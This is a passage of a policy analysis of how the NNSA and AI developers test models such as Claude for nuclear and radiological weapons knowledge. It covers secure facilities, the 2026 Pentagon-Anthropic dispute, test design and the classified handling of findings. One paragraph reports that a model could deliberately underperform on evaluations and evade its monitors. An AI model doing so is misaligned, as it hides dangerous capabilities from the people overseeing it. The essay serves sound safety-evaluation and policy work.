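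It also asked for technical and legal tools to move models into those facilities quickly and securely, including the government's own models, proprietary models such as Claude, and open-weight models. The legal tools may be the most useful item on the list, because a standing agreement could let a developer deliver each new model within days, without the two sides negotiating from scratch.

The 120-day deadline passed in February 2025, a month after Trump took office, and the NNSA has not publicly announced that it met it. The agency clearly has part of what the memorandum called for, since the 2026 cloud system is the kind of facility Biden's officials had in mind. But in its request to the Technology Modernization Fund, the NNSA complained that its AI infrastructure was too limited to evaluate models quickly, which suggests that it did not yet have the rapid testing the memorandum called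 for. It is difficult to call this a failure, because the memorandum required the department only to seek to develop the capability, which it could do for years.

It is also unclear whether the memorandum is still in force. Biden issued it to carry out part of his 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. That did not by itself cancel the memorandum, but the public record does not show whether officials still follow it. The testing did not depend on the memorandum. In November 2024, Axios questioned whether such partnerships would survive the change of president. This one did, and the NNSA and Anthropic announced their classifier seven months into Trump's term. A few months later, Anthropic entered a multi-year partnership with the Energy Department as part of the Genesis Mission, the department's programme for using AI in science. Anthropic listed the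 classifier among its past projects with the department when it announced the partnership.

### How the tested model can differ from the one on sale

The public learns little from a test if the model in the secure facility is not much like the one people use. The most obvious difference is age. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and the NNSA could keep testing it under the pilot until the following February. If the testers had found something alarming at the end, the public would already have had access to the model for eight months. Testing a model before its release avoids this problem but leaves very little time. CAISI had one week to test Opus 4.6's biological knowledge and one week to test its hacking ability. CAISI still ran hundreds of cyber challenges and found previously unknown flaws in real software, so a week can be productive when the tests are ready in advance.

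Computing hardware can add to the delay. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, citing the New York Times, says that intelligence agencies don't have enough of Nvidia's latest chips to run current models from OpenAI and other developers, but that Anthropic's Mythos also runs on older chips. If the NNSA's secure computers are similarly limited, its choice of models may depend partly on which ones those computers can run, and the most capable models usually need the most computing power.

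The tools available to the model can differ too. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on biological weapons, it gave the model search and research tools for the knowledge questions. For longer tasks, it added software that let the model work through many steps as an agent. It ran automated tests on several snapshots and helpful-only versions and reported the highest score. A model on an isolated network cannot search the live web, but the NNSA could load a large collection of documents for it to search instead. Without a substitute like this, the test would probably understate the risk, because a model with a search engine can piece together scattered public facts, as Morland did for *The Progressive*, far better than one relying only on its training.

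Missing safeguards cause the opposite error. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5, the version for the general public, has extra classifiers that screen for dangerous requests in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's own apps, a request that triggers one goes to an older model, Opus 4.8. Because the classifiers are separate software, an agency that received only the weights would be testing something close to Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected partners. The agency would then overestimate what an ordinary Fable 5 user could obtain. The results would still be useful, since anyone who stole the weights would get the model without the classifiers. But a single number for "Claude" would be misleading in either case.

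Anthropic has not said which version of a model the NNSA receives, whether it comes with tools, or what filters are applied to it. The system cards describe these conditions for the biological tests over many pages but cover nuclear and radiological risk together in one paragraph. None of this information is a weapons secret, and publishing it would help readers judge how much the NNSA's testing covers.

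### Running a model for government work

The government also runs commercial models on classified computers for its own use, which is easy to confuse with testing them. The best-documented case is Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos with 2,560 Nvidia "superchips". The laboratory moved it to a classified network in 2025. That August, the National Nuclear Security Administration announced in *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025) that Venado was running OpenAI's reasoning models for researchers at all three nuclear weapons laboratories. The researchers planned to use it to study, among other things, how plutonium ages.

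The transfer is much the same as for a test, since both put a commercial model on a classified machine for cleared users, but the users have different goals. A scientist studying plutonium wants the best answer Venado's model can give. A red-teamer who gets an equally good answer to a question about weapons has found a problem and needs to record it, work out how much it would help a novice and tell the developer. The Venado announcement doesn't describe that kind of work, and even daily use by many scientists might not show whether a model would help a terrorist.

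Government users may also have a different version of the model from the public. Anthropic offers them one called Claude Gov, which Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* describes as a favourite of defence staff. A developer has good reason to make such a version refuse less, since its users legitimately handle sensitive material. But test results from it would then be weak evidence of how the public version behaves.

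Still, government use makes testing easier. Once a laboratory's weapons experts are using a model on a secure machine, a red-teaming exercise needs little more than their time and the developer's permission. Anthropic's partnership also mixed testing with government use. In 2025, Axios described it as an effort to find ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments, which sounds more like preparing a product for government customers than protecting the public from it. An agency that relies on a model for its own research also has some reason to test it leniently.

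### The break in 2026

A dispute over military use of Claude, not over nuclear testing, put all this at risk. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude without restriction for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that act without human involvement. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that the argument came to a head over whether the military could use Claude to shoot down a missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack.

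On 27 February 2026, about an hour before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic to give way, Trump directed federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with the company's technology, but gave them six months to phase it out. The government's central purchasing agency cancelled the deal that had made Claude available across all three branches of government. According to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*, the places affected included Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory where Claude was available to all of the nearly 10,000 employees.

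Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further and announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have threatened the tests, because Amazon, which hosts them, also sells cloud services to the Pentagon and would have had to choose between that business and Claude. The formal version was milder. On 5 March the Pentagon said it had notified Anthropic that the company and its products were a supply chain risk, which Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) called unprecedented. Federal rules define a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary could sabotage or subvert a system. According to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the notice covered only customers who used Claude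 as a direct part of their military contracts. Microsoft's lawyers likewise concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence.

On that narrow reading, the designation would not have stopped the NNSA, which is part of the Energy Department. The president's order was the larger problem because it applied to every agency. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". The department has not published the result.

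Read literally, the order covered red-teaming Claude, because that work involves Anthropic's technology. But the order's purpose suggests that the testing should have been exempt. An agency that distrusts a product can consistently stop buying it, but if it also stops checking whether the product is dangerous, it leaves the public exposed. People could keep using Claude whatever the government did, so if the administration's low opinion of Anthropic was sincere, it had more reason to test the company's models.

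Anthropic went to court, with mixed results. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reported on 28 August that a federal judge in Northern California had found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products and called the designation unlawful retaliation. Four weeks later, the company lost in an appeals court (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). The Pentagon had made parallel designations under two different laws, so the rulings conflict less than they seem to.

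A supply chain designation is meant to prevent tampering with systems the government relies on. It has little to do with testing, where the NNSA wants to see the model exactly as the company made it. Even a complete victory for Anthropic in court would not have guaranteed that testing would resume, because a court can stop the government from punishing a company but would be unlikely to order an agency back into a voluntary research partnership.

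### Did the NNSA stop testing Claude?

The February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 contains the last public statement that the testing partnership was in place. Trump's order came the same month. After the spokesperson's comment in March, the public record does not show whether testing continued, stopped, or stopped and later resumed.

One possible sign that it stopped is that the June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists only chemical and biological weapons in its table of contents and its summary of weapons risks. The November and February cards each had a section on radiological and nuclear risks. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic could have dropped the section for other reasons. It had by then revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, and the weapons thresholds in the June card cover only chemical and biological weapons. The company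 also publishes separate reports on the risks of all its models, and a system card describes only what changes with a new one.

There is better evidence that the government was willing to make exceptions. The Decoder says that the NSA would probably keep receiving Anthropic's models for its classified networks despite the designation, and that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, personally approved the arrangement. In August the White House invited Anthropic to discuss a new programme of government tests. An exception that let the NNSA check whether Claude was dangerous should have been easier to justify than one that let an intelligence agency use it. The six-month phase-out would also have allowed testing to continue until late August without an exception. Testing therefore seems somewhat more likely to have continued quietly than to have stopped outright, but this is a guess based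 on what would have been sensible for officials to do, and no public document confirms it.

In February 2026 Anthropic was relying entirely on the NNSA for nuclear testing, and it has since released several more capable models. A drawback of this arrangement is that customers, members of Congress and foreign governments cannot tell from public documents whether anyone with access to nuclear secrets has examined those models. Anthropic or the NNSA could answer that in one sentence without revealing anything about weapons.

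### The June 2026 framework

Four months after ordering agencies to drop Anthropic, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary programme in which the government asks the leading developers for early access to their models. The programme covers hacking ability, not weapons of mass destruction. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), national security officials build a classified test of advanced cyber skills and set a threshold. A model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not define publicly. The government then asks participating developers for access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", which include companies that run critical infrastructure.

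The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation objects that nobody outside the agency is in a position to catch a mistake. It suggests that independent research centres with secure facilities, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, should assess the evaluations, with cleared officials making the final decision. The NNSA's nuclear testing is open to the same criticism, since the agency supplies the questions and answers and judges the results. Few outside organisations may see Restricted Data, but the weapons laboratories could check one another's testing, as Los Alamos and Livermore already do with their work on warheads.

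The administration has said little about how the cyber tests work. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported on 3 August that officials had settled the details, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. The White House official did not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, DiMolfetta reported.

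The early copy is the most useful part of the framework for nuclear testing. If the NSA can receive a model up to 30 days before its first release, the NNSA could in principle receive it too, which would eliminate the lag that affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Thirty days is too short for another year of expert red-teaming, but it is ample for a prepared set of automated questions followed by a few days of human probing. But a developer that agrees to a hacking test has not necessarily agreed to a nuclear one, and the public descriptions of the framework include no commitment by the NSA to pass models on to the NNSA.

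The NSA is also part of the Defense Department, which labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. If the government comes to get early access to models mainly through the NSA, a dispute between the Pentagon and a developer could interrupt nuclear and biological testing as well as cyber testing. Separate agreements with separate agencies are more complicated, but a single dispute is less likely to end them all.

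Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported in September that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK's AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, examined them. The institute had tested Opus 4.6 before its release, as CAISI had. Britain has nuclear weapons and its own cleared scientists, so it is one of the few countries that could provide a second opinion on a model's nuclear knowledge. Making the institute wait would leave less time to get that opinion before a model goes on sale.

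### Other developers and open-weight models

The Department of Energy does not name the developers whose models it tests for nuclear risk. Apart from Anthropic, OpenAI has the clearest connection to this testing. The Venado announcement says that Los Alamos had already worked with OpenAI on projects that improved AI safety and assessed its models' reasoning. OpenAI, like Anthropic, also agreed in August 2024 to let the AI Safety Institute test its models for national security risks before release. Neither fact establishes that the NNSA has red-teamed an OpenAI model for nuclear weapons knowledge as it did Claude.

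Public evidence of testing is even more limited for other American developers' models. Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic each won Pentagon deals worth up to $200 million in July 2025, but those were for using their models. The NNSA may well test all of these companies' models without disclosing it. It would be odd to test only Claude, because someone Claude refused could quickly turn to another chatbot. Access has probably become easier, too. Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government. Within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks, Scientific American reported. With more companies' models on secure machines, the NNSA has less need to arrange hosting from scratch.

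The NNSA needs no agreement with the developer to test an open-weight model. It can download the model, carry it into a secure facility and question it for as long as it likes without telling the developer, who may be in a country that would never sign a contract with an American weapons agency. The testers can train away the model's refusals, as a malicious user could, and attach whatever tools they think such a user would have. They can also keep the copy to compare with later models, and a presidential order against a supplier need not interrupt the work. The secure facility still needs enough computing power to run the model, which is a great deal for the largest ones.

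The drawback of testing without consent is that, unless the developer cooperates, the NNSA gets the model on the same day as everyone else, so the test can't influence the decision to release it. If a test of Claude gives a worrying result, Anthropic can retrain the model or put a filter in front of it. The developer of an open-weight model can improve the next version, but the copies people have already downloaded will keep working, most of them without a filter that the NNSA or anyone else controls.

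## Designing tests of dangerous nuclear knowledge

Once a copy of the model is running in a secure facility, the testers have to decide what to ask it and how to judge the replies. The question "Could Claude help someone build a nuclear weapon?" is too vague to test, because the same reply could save a physicist a month of work and be useless to a teenager. Testers have to specify who they are worried about, which part of the work that person needs help with, and what that person could have found without the model.

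The NNSA has not published its test design choices. AI companies that test with unclassified material have published some of theirs. The best evidence on how far people can get without AI comes from a secret experiment that a weapons laboratory ran in the 1960s.

### Who is asking, and for what

A lone amateur, an organised group and a government would want different things from a chatbot. The amateur needs help with everything, including physical skills that are hard to learn from text. A group may have money and a few trained members who lack experience. A government already has physicists and factories, so a chatbot would mostly save it time.

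Companies have mostly tested for the weaker actors. They usually treat nuclear weapons as part of a broader category, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues write in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* that a model crosses Amazon's threshold if it gives interactive, expert-level instruction that goes beyond public tools and lets a non-expert reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) uses a threshold based on people with low to medium resources. On either definition, a model that saved a hostile government two years would not count as dangerous. A company can reasonably leave the risk from governments to the NNSA, which may well be covering it. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes the agency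 as assessing "nuclear proliferation risks", a phrase that normally refers to the spread of weapons to new states.

A nuclear weapons effort involves getting the material, designing, making and delivering a device, and hiding the work. Some attackers would skip most of these steps. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, a joint project of the leading developers and outside nuclear specialists, gives the example of an attack on a facility that processes nuclear or radiological material. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) also concentrates on criminals and others who might misuse AI against nuclear materials and facilities. A test that covers only weapons physics would miss whether a model could help with such attacks.

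The workstream's members want to agree on threat models (descriptions of who might do what, and how) and on ways to test for them. They will publish only what experts have reviewed, because a paper on this subject might spread dangerous information or draw attention to an idea that nobody malicious had considered. That is a sensible reason to withhold detailed scenarios, but a weaker one for withholding a sentence on which actors and stages a test covers, since Amazon and Google have published that information about their own tests without obvious harm.

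Testers also need a baseline, because uplift is the chance that someone succeeds with the model and public sources, minus the chance that they succeed with public sources alone. If 15 in 100 determined amateurs could produce a sound plan using a library and a search engine, and 20 in 100 could do it with the model as well, the uplift would be five percentage points.

Public sources now include other chatbots, which makes it hard to choose a baseline. A developer that compares its new model with a rival already on sale will find almost no uplift, and so will the rival when it releases its next model, even if both companies' models have gone far beyond what a person could find on the web in 2022. Comparing with a search engine avoids this problem but exaggerates how much safer the world would be without that one model. It would be best to report both comparisons.

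Each company makes these choices for itself, so their results are hard to compare. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) found that existing studies differ in how they define a non-expert, which threats they include, what baseline they use, how they score answers and how they turn scores into a decision. The researchers, several of whom also worked on Amazon's assessment, propose a common framework.

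### Why material matters more than design

Most specialists still share General Groves's view that getting the nuclear material is the hardest part of making a weapon. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, calls access to this material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. In one document it released, the Livermore laboratory estimated in the 1960s that a plutonium production plant for an imaginary small country would cost about $60 million (roughly $600 million in today's money) and need several hundred staff. A chatbot might help the staff, but the country would still have to build the plant.

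A simple calculation shows what this means for testing. Treat the chance of success as the chance of getting the material multiplied by the chance of completing each later stage. If a group has one chance in a thousand of getting enough material, even a flawless design adviser can't raise its overall chance above one in a thousand. For a government that already has a suitable reactor, the chance of getting material is close to one, and design help could matter a good deal more. (The stages aren't really independent. A group that trusts its design may try harder to get the material.)

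Testers should therefore check carefully whether a model helps people produce, steal or smuggle material, or hide what they are doing. A test writer could easily neglect questions on these topics because they sound less alarming than questions about bombs, and many have innocent uses in industry and customs work.

This reasoning does not apply to radiological devices, because the material for them is much easier to find. Someone building one would mostly need to obtain a source unnoticed and survive handling it. The damage is also much smaller than from a nuclear weapon, which makes it hard to choose a threshold. Google counts a model as dangerous only if the help it gives adds expected harm "at severe scale". A single dirty bomb might never qualify, however much the model helped. Testers who want to detect radiological risk need a lower threshold than the one for nuclear weapons, or they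 will conclude that there is no risk regardless of the test results.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, before China's first nuclear test, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had nuclear weapons. American analysts were wondering which country would be next, which they called the Nth country problem. That spring, the Livermore laboratory set out to test whether a small country could design a weapon without access to secrets.

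It gave the job to two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. A third, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They had to produce a credible design for a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield, large enough that building a few would make a real difference to a small nation's foreign relations. They could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers, but they had to avoid classified information. All three received Q clearances anyway, because anything they designed would be classified as soon as they created it.

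The committee supervising the physicists communicated with them only in writing. According to James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited the final report, the managers wanted to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". The physicists might have learned which idea was right from a weapons expert's reaction, which would have ruined the experiment.

The physicists could have designed a uranium weapon like the one used on Hiroshima much sooner, but they chose the more difficult plutonium type, partly because they found it more interesting. F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, who wrote a critique for the final report, thought this was a natural choice for a scientist but that a government might care more about speed. The laboratory had expected the work to take a year. The physicists had a rough design by the end of 1965 and finished their draft report in December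 1966, after about three person-years of work over nearly three years. The project ended in April 1967 with a "hypothetical test", because nobody had built the device.

Dobson and Selden seem to have succeeded. A State Department notice from the time describes the result as a workable design. They had to brief officials around the country before anyone told them how they had done. Decades later, Dobson recalled Frank telling them that the weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Dobson and Selden believed that a country could rely on their design without testing it, but they saw no way for a country to rely on an untested hydrogen bomb.

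The Nuclear Museum is more cautious and treats the result as unknown. It points out that the physicists judged their success partly by how their audiences reacted, with civilian officials looking stunned and scientists looking unsurprised. It also notes the doubts in Eby and Germain's critique, which the government has heavily redacted. The Department of Energy still withholds the list of publications the physicists read, although all of them were public. In 1967 the only unclassified facts about the experiment were that the physicists had used open sources and that they had succeeded.

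Even if the design was sound, it doesn't show that anyone could have produced it. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have succeeded, Frank suggested not, and put these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also worked inside a weapons laboratory, with its library and computers, and the report has a section on possible security leaks they came across. They didn't have to obtain material or build anything. Frank thought stolen blueprints would convey only some basic facts, and that the understanding needed to use them was much harder to pass on. Sociologists call this tacit knowledge, the skill people pick up through practice and from colleagues rather than by reading.

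The experiment is still a good model for an AI test. Livermore specified the actor and the goal, controlled what information the participants could use, and had people with secret knowledge judge the result. Any claim of uplift needs a baseline, and the experiment measured one for design work by very good physicists. That baseline was already high in 1967, so a chatbot could do little for such physicists except save time, but it could do far more for the people Frank thought would have failed.

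### What each kind of test can show

Expert conversation is the most flexible test. A specialist plays the part of an attacker, asks follow-up questions, and checks whether the model notices deliberate mistakes. Google's experts work through scenarios divided into stages, with a short summary of what the internet alone would provide for each stage. Expert conversation gives a good idea of the most a model can offer, but it is less informative about what a novice would get, since a specialist knows what to ask and recognises the useful parts of a bad answer. Experts are also slow, expensive and prone to disagree.

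Automated question sets are quick and repeatable, which matters when developers release a new model every few weeks, but they are useful mainly for ruling out danger. As Google DeepMind notes, the knowledge in multiple-choice questions is necessary to cause harm but not sufficient. A model that fails basic nuclear physics is unlikely to help anyone with a weapon, but one that answers every question correctly may only be useful for teaching the subject. Open-ended questions reveal more because the model has to produce the answer rather than recognise it, but someone has to mark the responses.

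In a long task, the model works through a problem over many steps, perhaps with calculation software, and the tester judges the finished product. Long tasks come closest to what recent models do for paying customers. They also test whether a model can find and fix its own errors, which a one-line question can't show. Public descriptions of testing models for nuclear knowledge do not include a long task. A realistic one would require a secure facility, since the product might be a nuclear secret.

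Only a comparison with a control group measures uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare the results. Google drew on one such trial, which Panoplia Laboratories ran and the Frontier Model Forum helped to fund. The trial tested whether language models helped novices do physical laboratory work in a biological threat scenario. The control group had only the internet.

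A nuclear version would be much harder to run. Volunteers wouldn't get plutonium, so they could only plan on paper, and the trial would provide little evidence about tacit knowledge. The best participants might also write down Restricted Data. Livermore dealt with that by giving its young physicists clearances, but doing this for a few dozen novices would be odd and slow. A smaller trial might not be very informative. If 3 of 20 people succeeded without the model and 7 of 20 with it, the uplift would look large, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about a quarter of the time.

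### What developers have published

OpenAI's system card for its model o1, published in December 2024, contains one of the fullest public accounts of a test of a model's nuclear knowledge. Nine specialists in radiological and nuclear subjects, with backgrounds in industry and government, questioned a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse. They first learned the company's definitions of low, medium, high and critical risk so that they would judge answers by the same standard.

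OpenAI also used two sets of multiple-choice questions written by Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer at MIT. The larger set had 222 questions on subjects relevant to nonproliferation, including reactor physics, enrichment, detection, theft of material and weapons design. OpenAI reported that o1 beat its older model GPT-4o by 20% on this set. The other set had 87 questions meant to require expert and tacit knowledge, links between fields and extra calculation. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 70% on these.

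With only 87 questions, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so a modest improvement in the next model could easily be noise. It is also doubtful that the questions tested tacit knowledge in Frank's sense, because people can write down anything that fits into a multiple-choice option. The score was about the same before and after safety training, as one would expect if the questions measured the model's knowledge rather than its willingness to help.

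OpenAI's own tests used no classified information, so it concluded that a full assessment would need the Department of Energy's help. The headline ratings in its more recent *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI's ability to improve itself, but not nuclear risk.

Google tests for all four kinds of CBRN weapon. Gemini 3 Pro's answers in the biological, chemical and radiological scenarios mostly lacked the detail or the correct steps an attacker would need. Its answers in the nuclear scenarios were generally accurate and could be acted on, but contained little that was not already on the web. Outside testers rated the model's potential for radiological and nuclear misuse "moderate", the second-lowest point on a four-point scale, and found its answers too incomplete to give significant uplift.

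Google's finding that the model gives little nuclear uplift depends almost entirely on the baseline. A novice who would have given up after a week of searching might benefit from having an accurate answer in one place. Google publishes no nuclear scores or question counts, so outsiders can't tell how close the decision was.

The decision rule has changed too. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached Google's alert threshold for CBRN, a warning level below the point at which Google considers a model dangerous. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did not, because Google had changed the framework to focus on expected real-world harm rather than capability alone. That may well be a better measure, but it means we can't conclude from the two results that the newer model knows less.

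Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) described the new model's CBRN information as "highly accurate and actionable". The company had described Gemini 3 Pro's information as accurate but only "occasionally actionable". Google still found the answers neither new enough nor complete enough to reach the alert threshold, but the margin appears to be shrinking. The company's most recent report, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), again assesses CBRN risk and includes outside testing. Its assessment of how well safeguards withstand attack has sections on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological harm, but none on nuclear weapons.

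Other companies use the CBRN label for tests that barely cover nuclear weapons. Krishna and colleagues report Amazon's results on 1,273 biology questions, 408 chemistry questions and two tests of laboratory procedures. The chemistry set apparently includes some work with radioactive substances. Amazon's outside experts then wrote 120 prompts, all about biology. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of what the leading companies test, is also mostly about biology.

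xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is more candid, since the company states that it does not evaluate nuclear or radiological capabilities. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has a section on CBRN, though Amazon's example shows that the heading alone guarantees little.

### What a test built from public knowledge misses

An uncleared physicist who grades a model's answers against the published literature has to mark any answer that disagrees with it as wrong. A dangerous answer that correctly states a fact governments have kept secret therefore gets the same grade as a harmless mistake.

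The limits of testing with public information hardly mattered when models knew less than the textbooks, but they matter more as models improve. A model that answers nearly every public question correctly can barely improve its score, and any further gain in weapons knowledge would appear only in answers that contradict the answer key or go beyond it. Google's practice of comparing answers with the web helps find new information. But an expert still has to decide whether a claim that isn't on the web is true, and for some weapons questions only a person with access to Restricted Data can do that.

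A public test can also include the wrong questions. A question about a real obstacle to building a weapon may reveal more than many questions about textbook physics. People who write public tests have to guess what those obstacles are, while the NNSA knows from experience which problems held up its own designers and has intelligence on where other countries got stuck.

Public tests can still detect a model that coaches novices well, because most of what a novice lacks is in textbooks. They also work well for radiological risk, and they are the only nuclear tests that outsiders can check. It makes sense to run a public test on every model and use cleared experts for questions where the public answer is missing or might be wrong.

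Secrecy does not prevent a model from deliberately doing badly on a test and so appearing safe. Some recent models can tell when they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being caught. The Gemini 4 Argon report has a section on the same problem in its CBRN chapter. Underperformance would be especially hard to detect in a classified test, because the engineers who know the model best cannot read the transcripts.

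### Do chatbots add any danger?

Some critics think all this testing targets a danger that barely exists. They argue, in a case the journalist Matthew Gault set out in WIRED in October 2025, that the physics of the first bombs is about 80 years old and public, while the details of modern weapons are secret and so not in a model's training data. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute makes the second of these arguments. The usual reply is that a model can combine scattered facts and guide a user through mistakes.

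The Nth Country Experiment supports both sides. Sceptics can point out that three people produced a workable design without AI, using a library from the 1960s. But they also did it without modern secrets. A simple weapon of the Hiroshima era would be catastrophic, so a model that had never seen a classified document could still give dangerous help. The question is then how many more people could do what Dobson and Selden did with a model's help, or how much faster they could do it.

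Livermore barred experts from raising their eyebrows at its physicists' ideas because it thought a flicker of surprise could save the physicists from a dead end. A chatbot reacts to every idea a user types in and explains its reaction. A weapons designer's expression reflected secret knowledge, whereas the chatbot has only public physics and its own reasoning, and it may be wrong. But it can catch a misplaced factor or a misread paper without secret knowledge.

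Khlaaf's claim that a model is only as good as its training data is weaker now than it was in 2025. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can find previously unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Flaws that nobody knew about were not in the training data. The comparison with weapons is imperfect, because a model searching for software flaws can run an attack and immediately see whether it works, while someone designing a weapon has no such test. A model might therefore produce a correct secret along with a dozen plausible errors and have no way to identify the correct one. Better simulation software would make this less of a limitation.

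xAI has a different reason for doubting the danger. It rates the risk from its models as low because strong international controls already exist to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. This is the best argument on the sceptical side, at least for nuclear weapons in the hands of individuals and small groups, since those controls restrict the material and a chatbot can't hand it over. It works less well for states that have their own material, and badly for radiological devices. It also assumes that AI won't help people get around the controls, which the Department of Energy has warned Congress that it might. That can be tested, and xAI's argument would be more convincing if the company had tested it.

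On the published evidence, a lone amateur with a chatbot is very unlikely to build a nuclear weapon. A model could much more plausibly help a skilled team or a government, but the companies' thresholds mostly leave out those cases. The NNSA could measure this help by repeating the Nth Country Experiment in a secure facility. One team of young physicists would have the open literature, a second would also have a current model, and in a third run the model would work alone. Weapons designers would judge all the results. The model's run might take days, rather than the three years of the original experiment. The NNSA hasn't publicly reported trying anything like this.

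## Returning findings to the developer and reporting them to the public

If NNSA testers find that Claude can help with part of a nuclear weapon, Anthropic needs to learn enough to respond, although its staff without clearances are not allowed to read the transcript. The public also has an interest in the result but is entitled to see even less.

### How a finding leaves the facility

Anthropic and the NNSA haven't published their procedure, but the rules on nuclear secrets imply roughly how it works. A tester would write up the finding inside the facility, and a trained reviewer would check the write-up against the Energy Department's classification guides. Someone would then prepare a version that can leave the facility, removing the question, the model's answer and the reason the answer matters, and describing the rest in more general terms. A note that Claude spotted a particular mistake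 in a particular calculation might become a warning that Claude gives useful help in one broad subject.

The reviewer has to read this version alongside what the agency has already sent, in case the two together reveal a secret. Its final marking determines who may hold it. Uncleared staff at Anthropic can receive controlled unclassified information on agreed conditions, but the company can't post it on its website.

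In ordinary red-teaming, the most useful thing a tester can give engineers is the exact exchange that went wrong. The engineers rerun it, look for other wordings that have the same effect, retrain the model and check that the problem has gone. Here they get only a general description, so they have to invent their own examples, which may not resemble the real ones. They also can't tell whether a repair worked until the NNSA tests the model again in the secure facility. The agency's risk indicators partly make up for this by showing engineers which topics to worry about.

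### Why confirming an answer can reveal a secret

Removing the technical detail from a finding doesn't always make it safe to share. If Claude accurately describes a secret component and a tester tells Anthropic that the description is right, the tester has confirmed a secret to the company without adding any technical detail.

The Energy Department has long had this problem with books and articles. Its "no comment" policy forbids people with clearances to confirm possible secrets that appear in print. The policy only works if they treat false claims the same way as true ones, because an official who denied only the false claims would soon reveal which ones were true. The department departed from this policy in 1979, when it told *The Progressive* that a significant part of the hydrogen bomb article was secret, which implied that much of it was correct.

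Confirming which of a model's answers is right could save a weapons programme years. Suppose Claude, asked the same question many times, gives four different answers, one of them right, and the programme would need two years to try each. Trying them in random order would take two and a half tries on average, or five years. If a cleared expert had marked the right answer, it would take two years.

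Indirect hints can also reveal sensitive information. If the NNSA asked Anthropic to make Claude refuse one narrow question, the request would suggest that Claude's answer was worth hiding. Asking for caution across a whole subject, including where Claude's answers are wrong or harmless, is safer, but Claude may then refuse more ordinary questions from students and engineers.

Even scores can reveal answers. A developer that knew the test questions could submit two versions of a model that differed in a single answer. If the second version scored one point higher, the developer would know that its answer was right, and with enough versions it could reconstruct the whole answer key. Anthropic doesn't know the questions, so it can learn very little about any particular answer from an overall score. Keeping the questions secret makes it safer to release the results. The NNSA could reduce the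 remaining risk by rounding scores or reporting only broad bands.

### What Anthropic can decide with what it gets

Anthropic describes its side of the arrangement in section 7.2.2 of the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November 2025. The company does not run its own tests of its models' nuclear or radiological knowledge. To protect sensitive nuclear information, the NNSA gives it "only high-level metrics and guidance". Anthropic does not publish the results, but it uses them to develop safety measures with the agency.

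It doesn't explain what a high-level metric is. The metric could be a percentage, a comparison with the previous model or a rating such as "moderate". Guidance on topics is enough to start building a filter, and a comparison with the previous model shows whether the new one needs more protection. But a score of, say, 60% doesn't help a company decide whether to release a model unless the two sides agreed beforehand what score would be too high. Neither side has said whether such a threshold exists.

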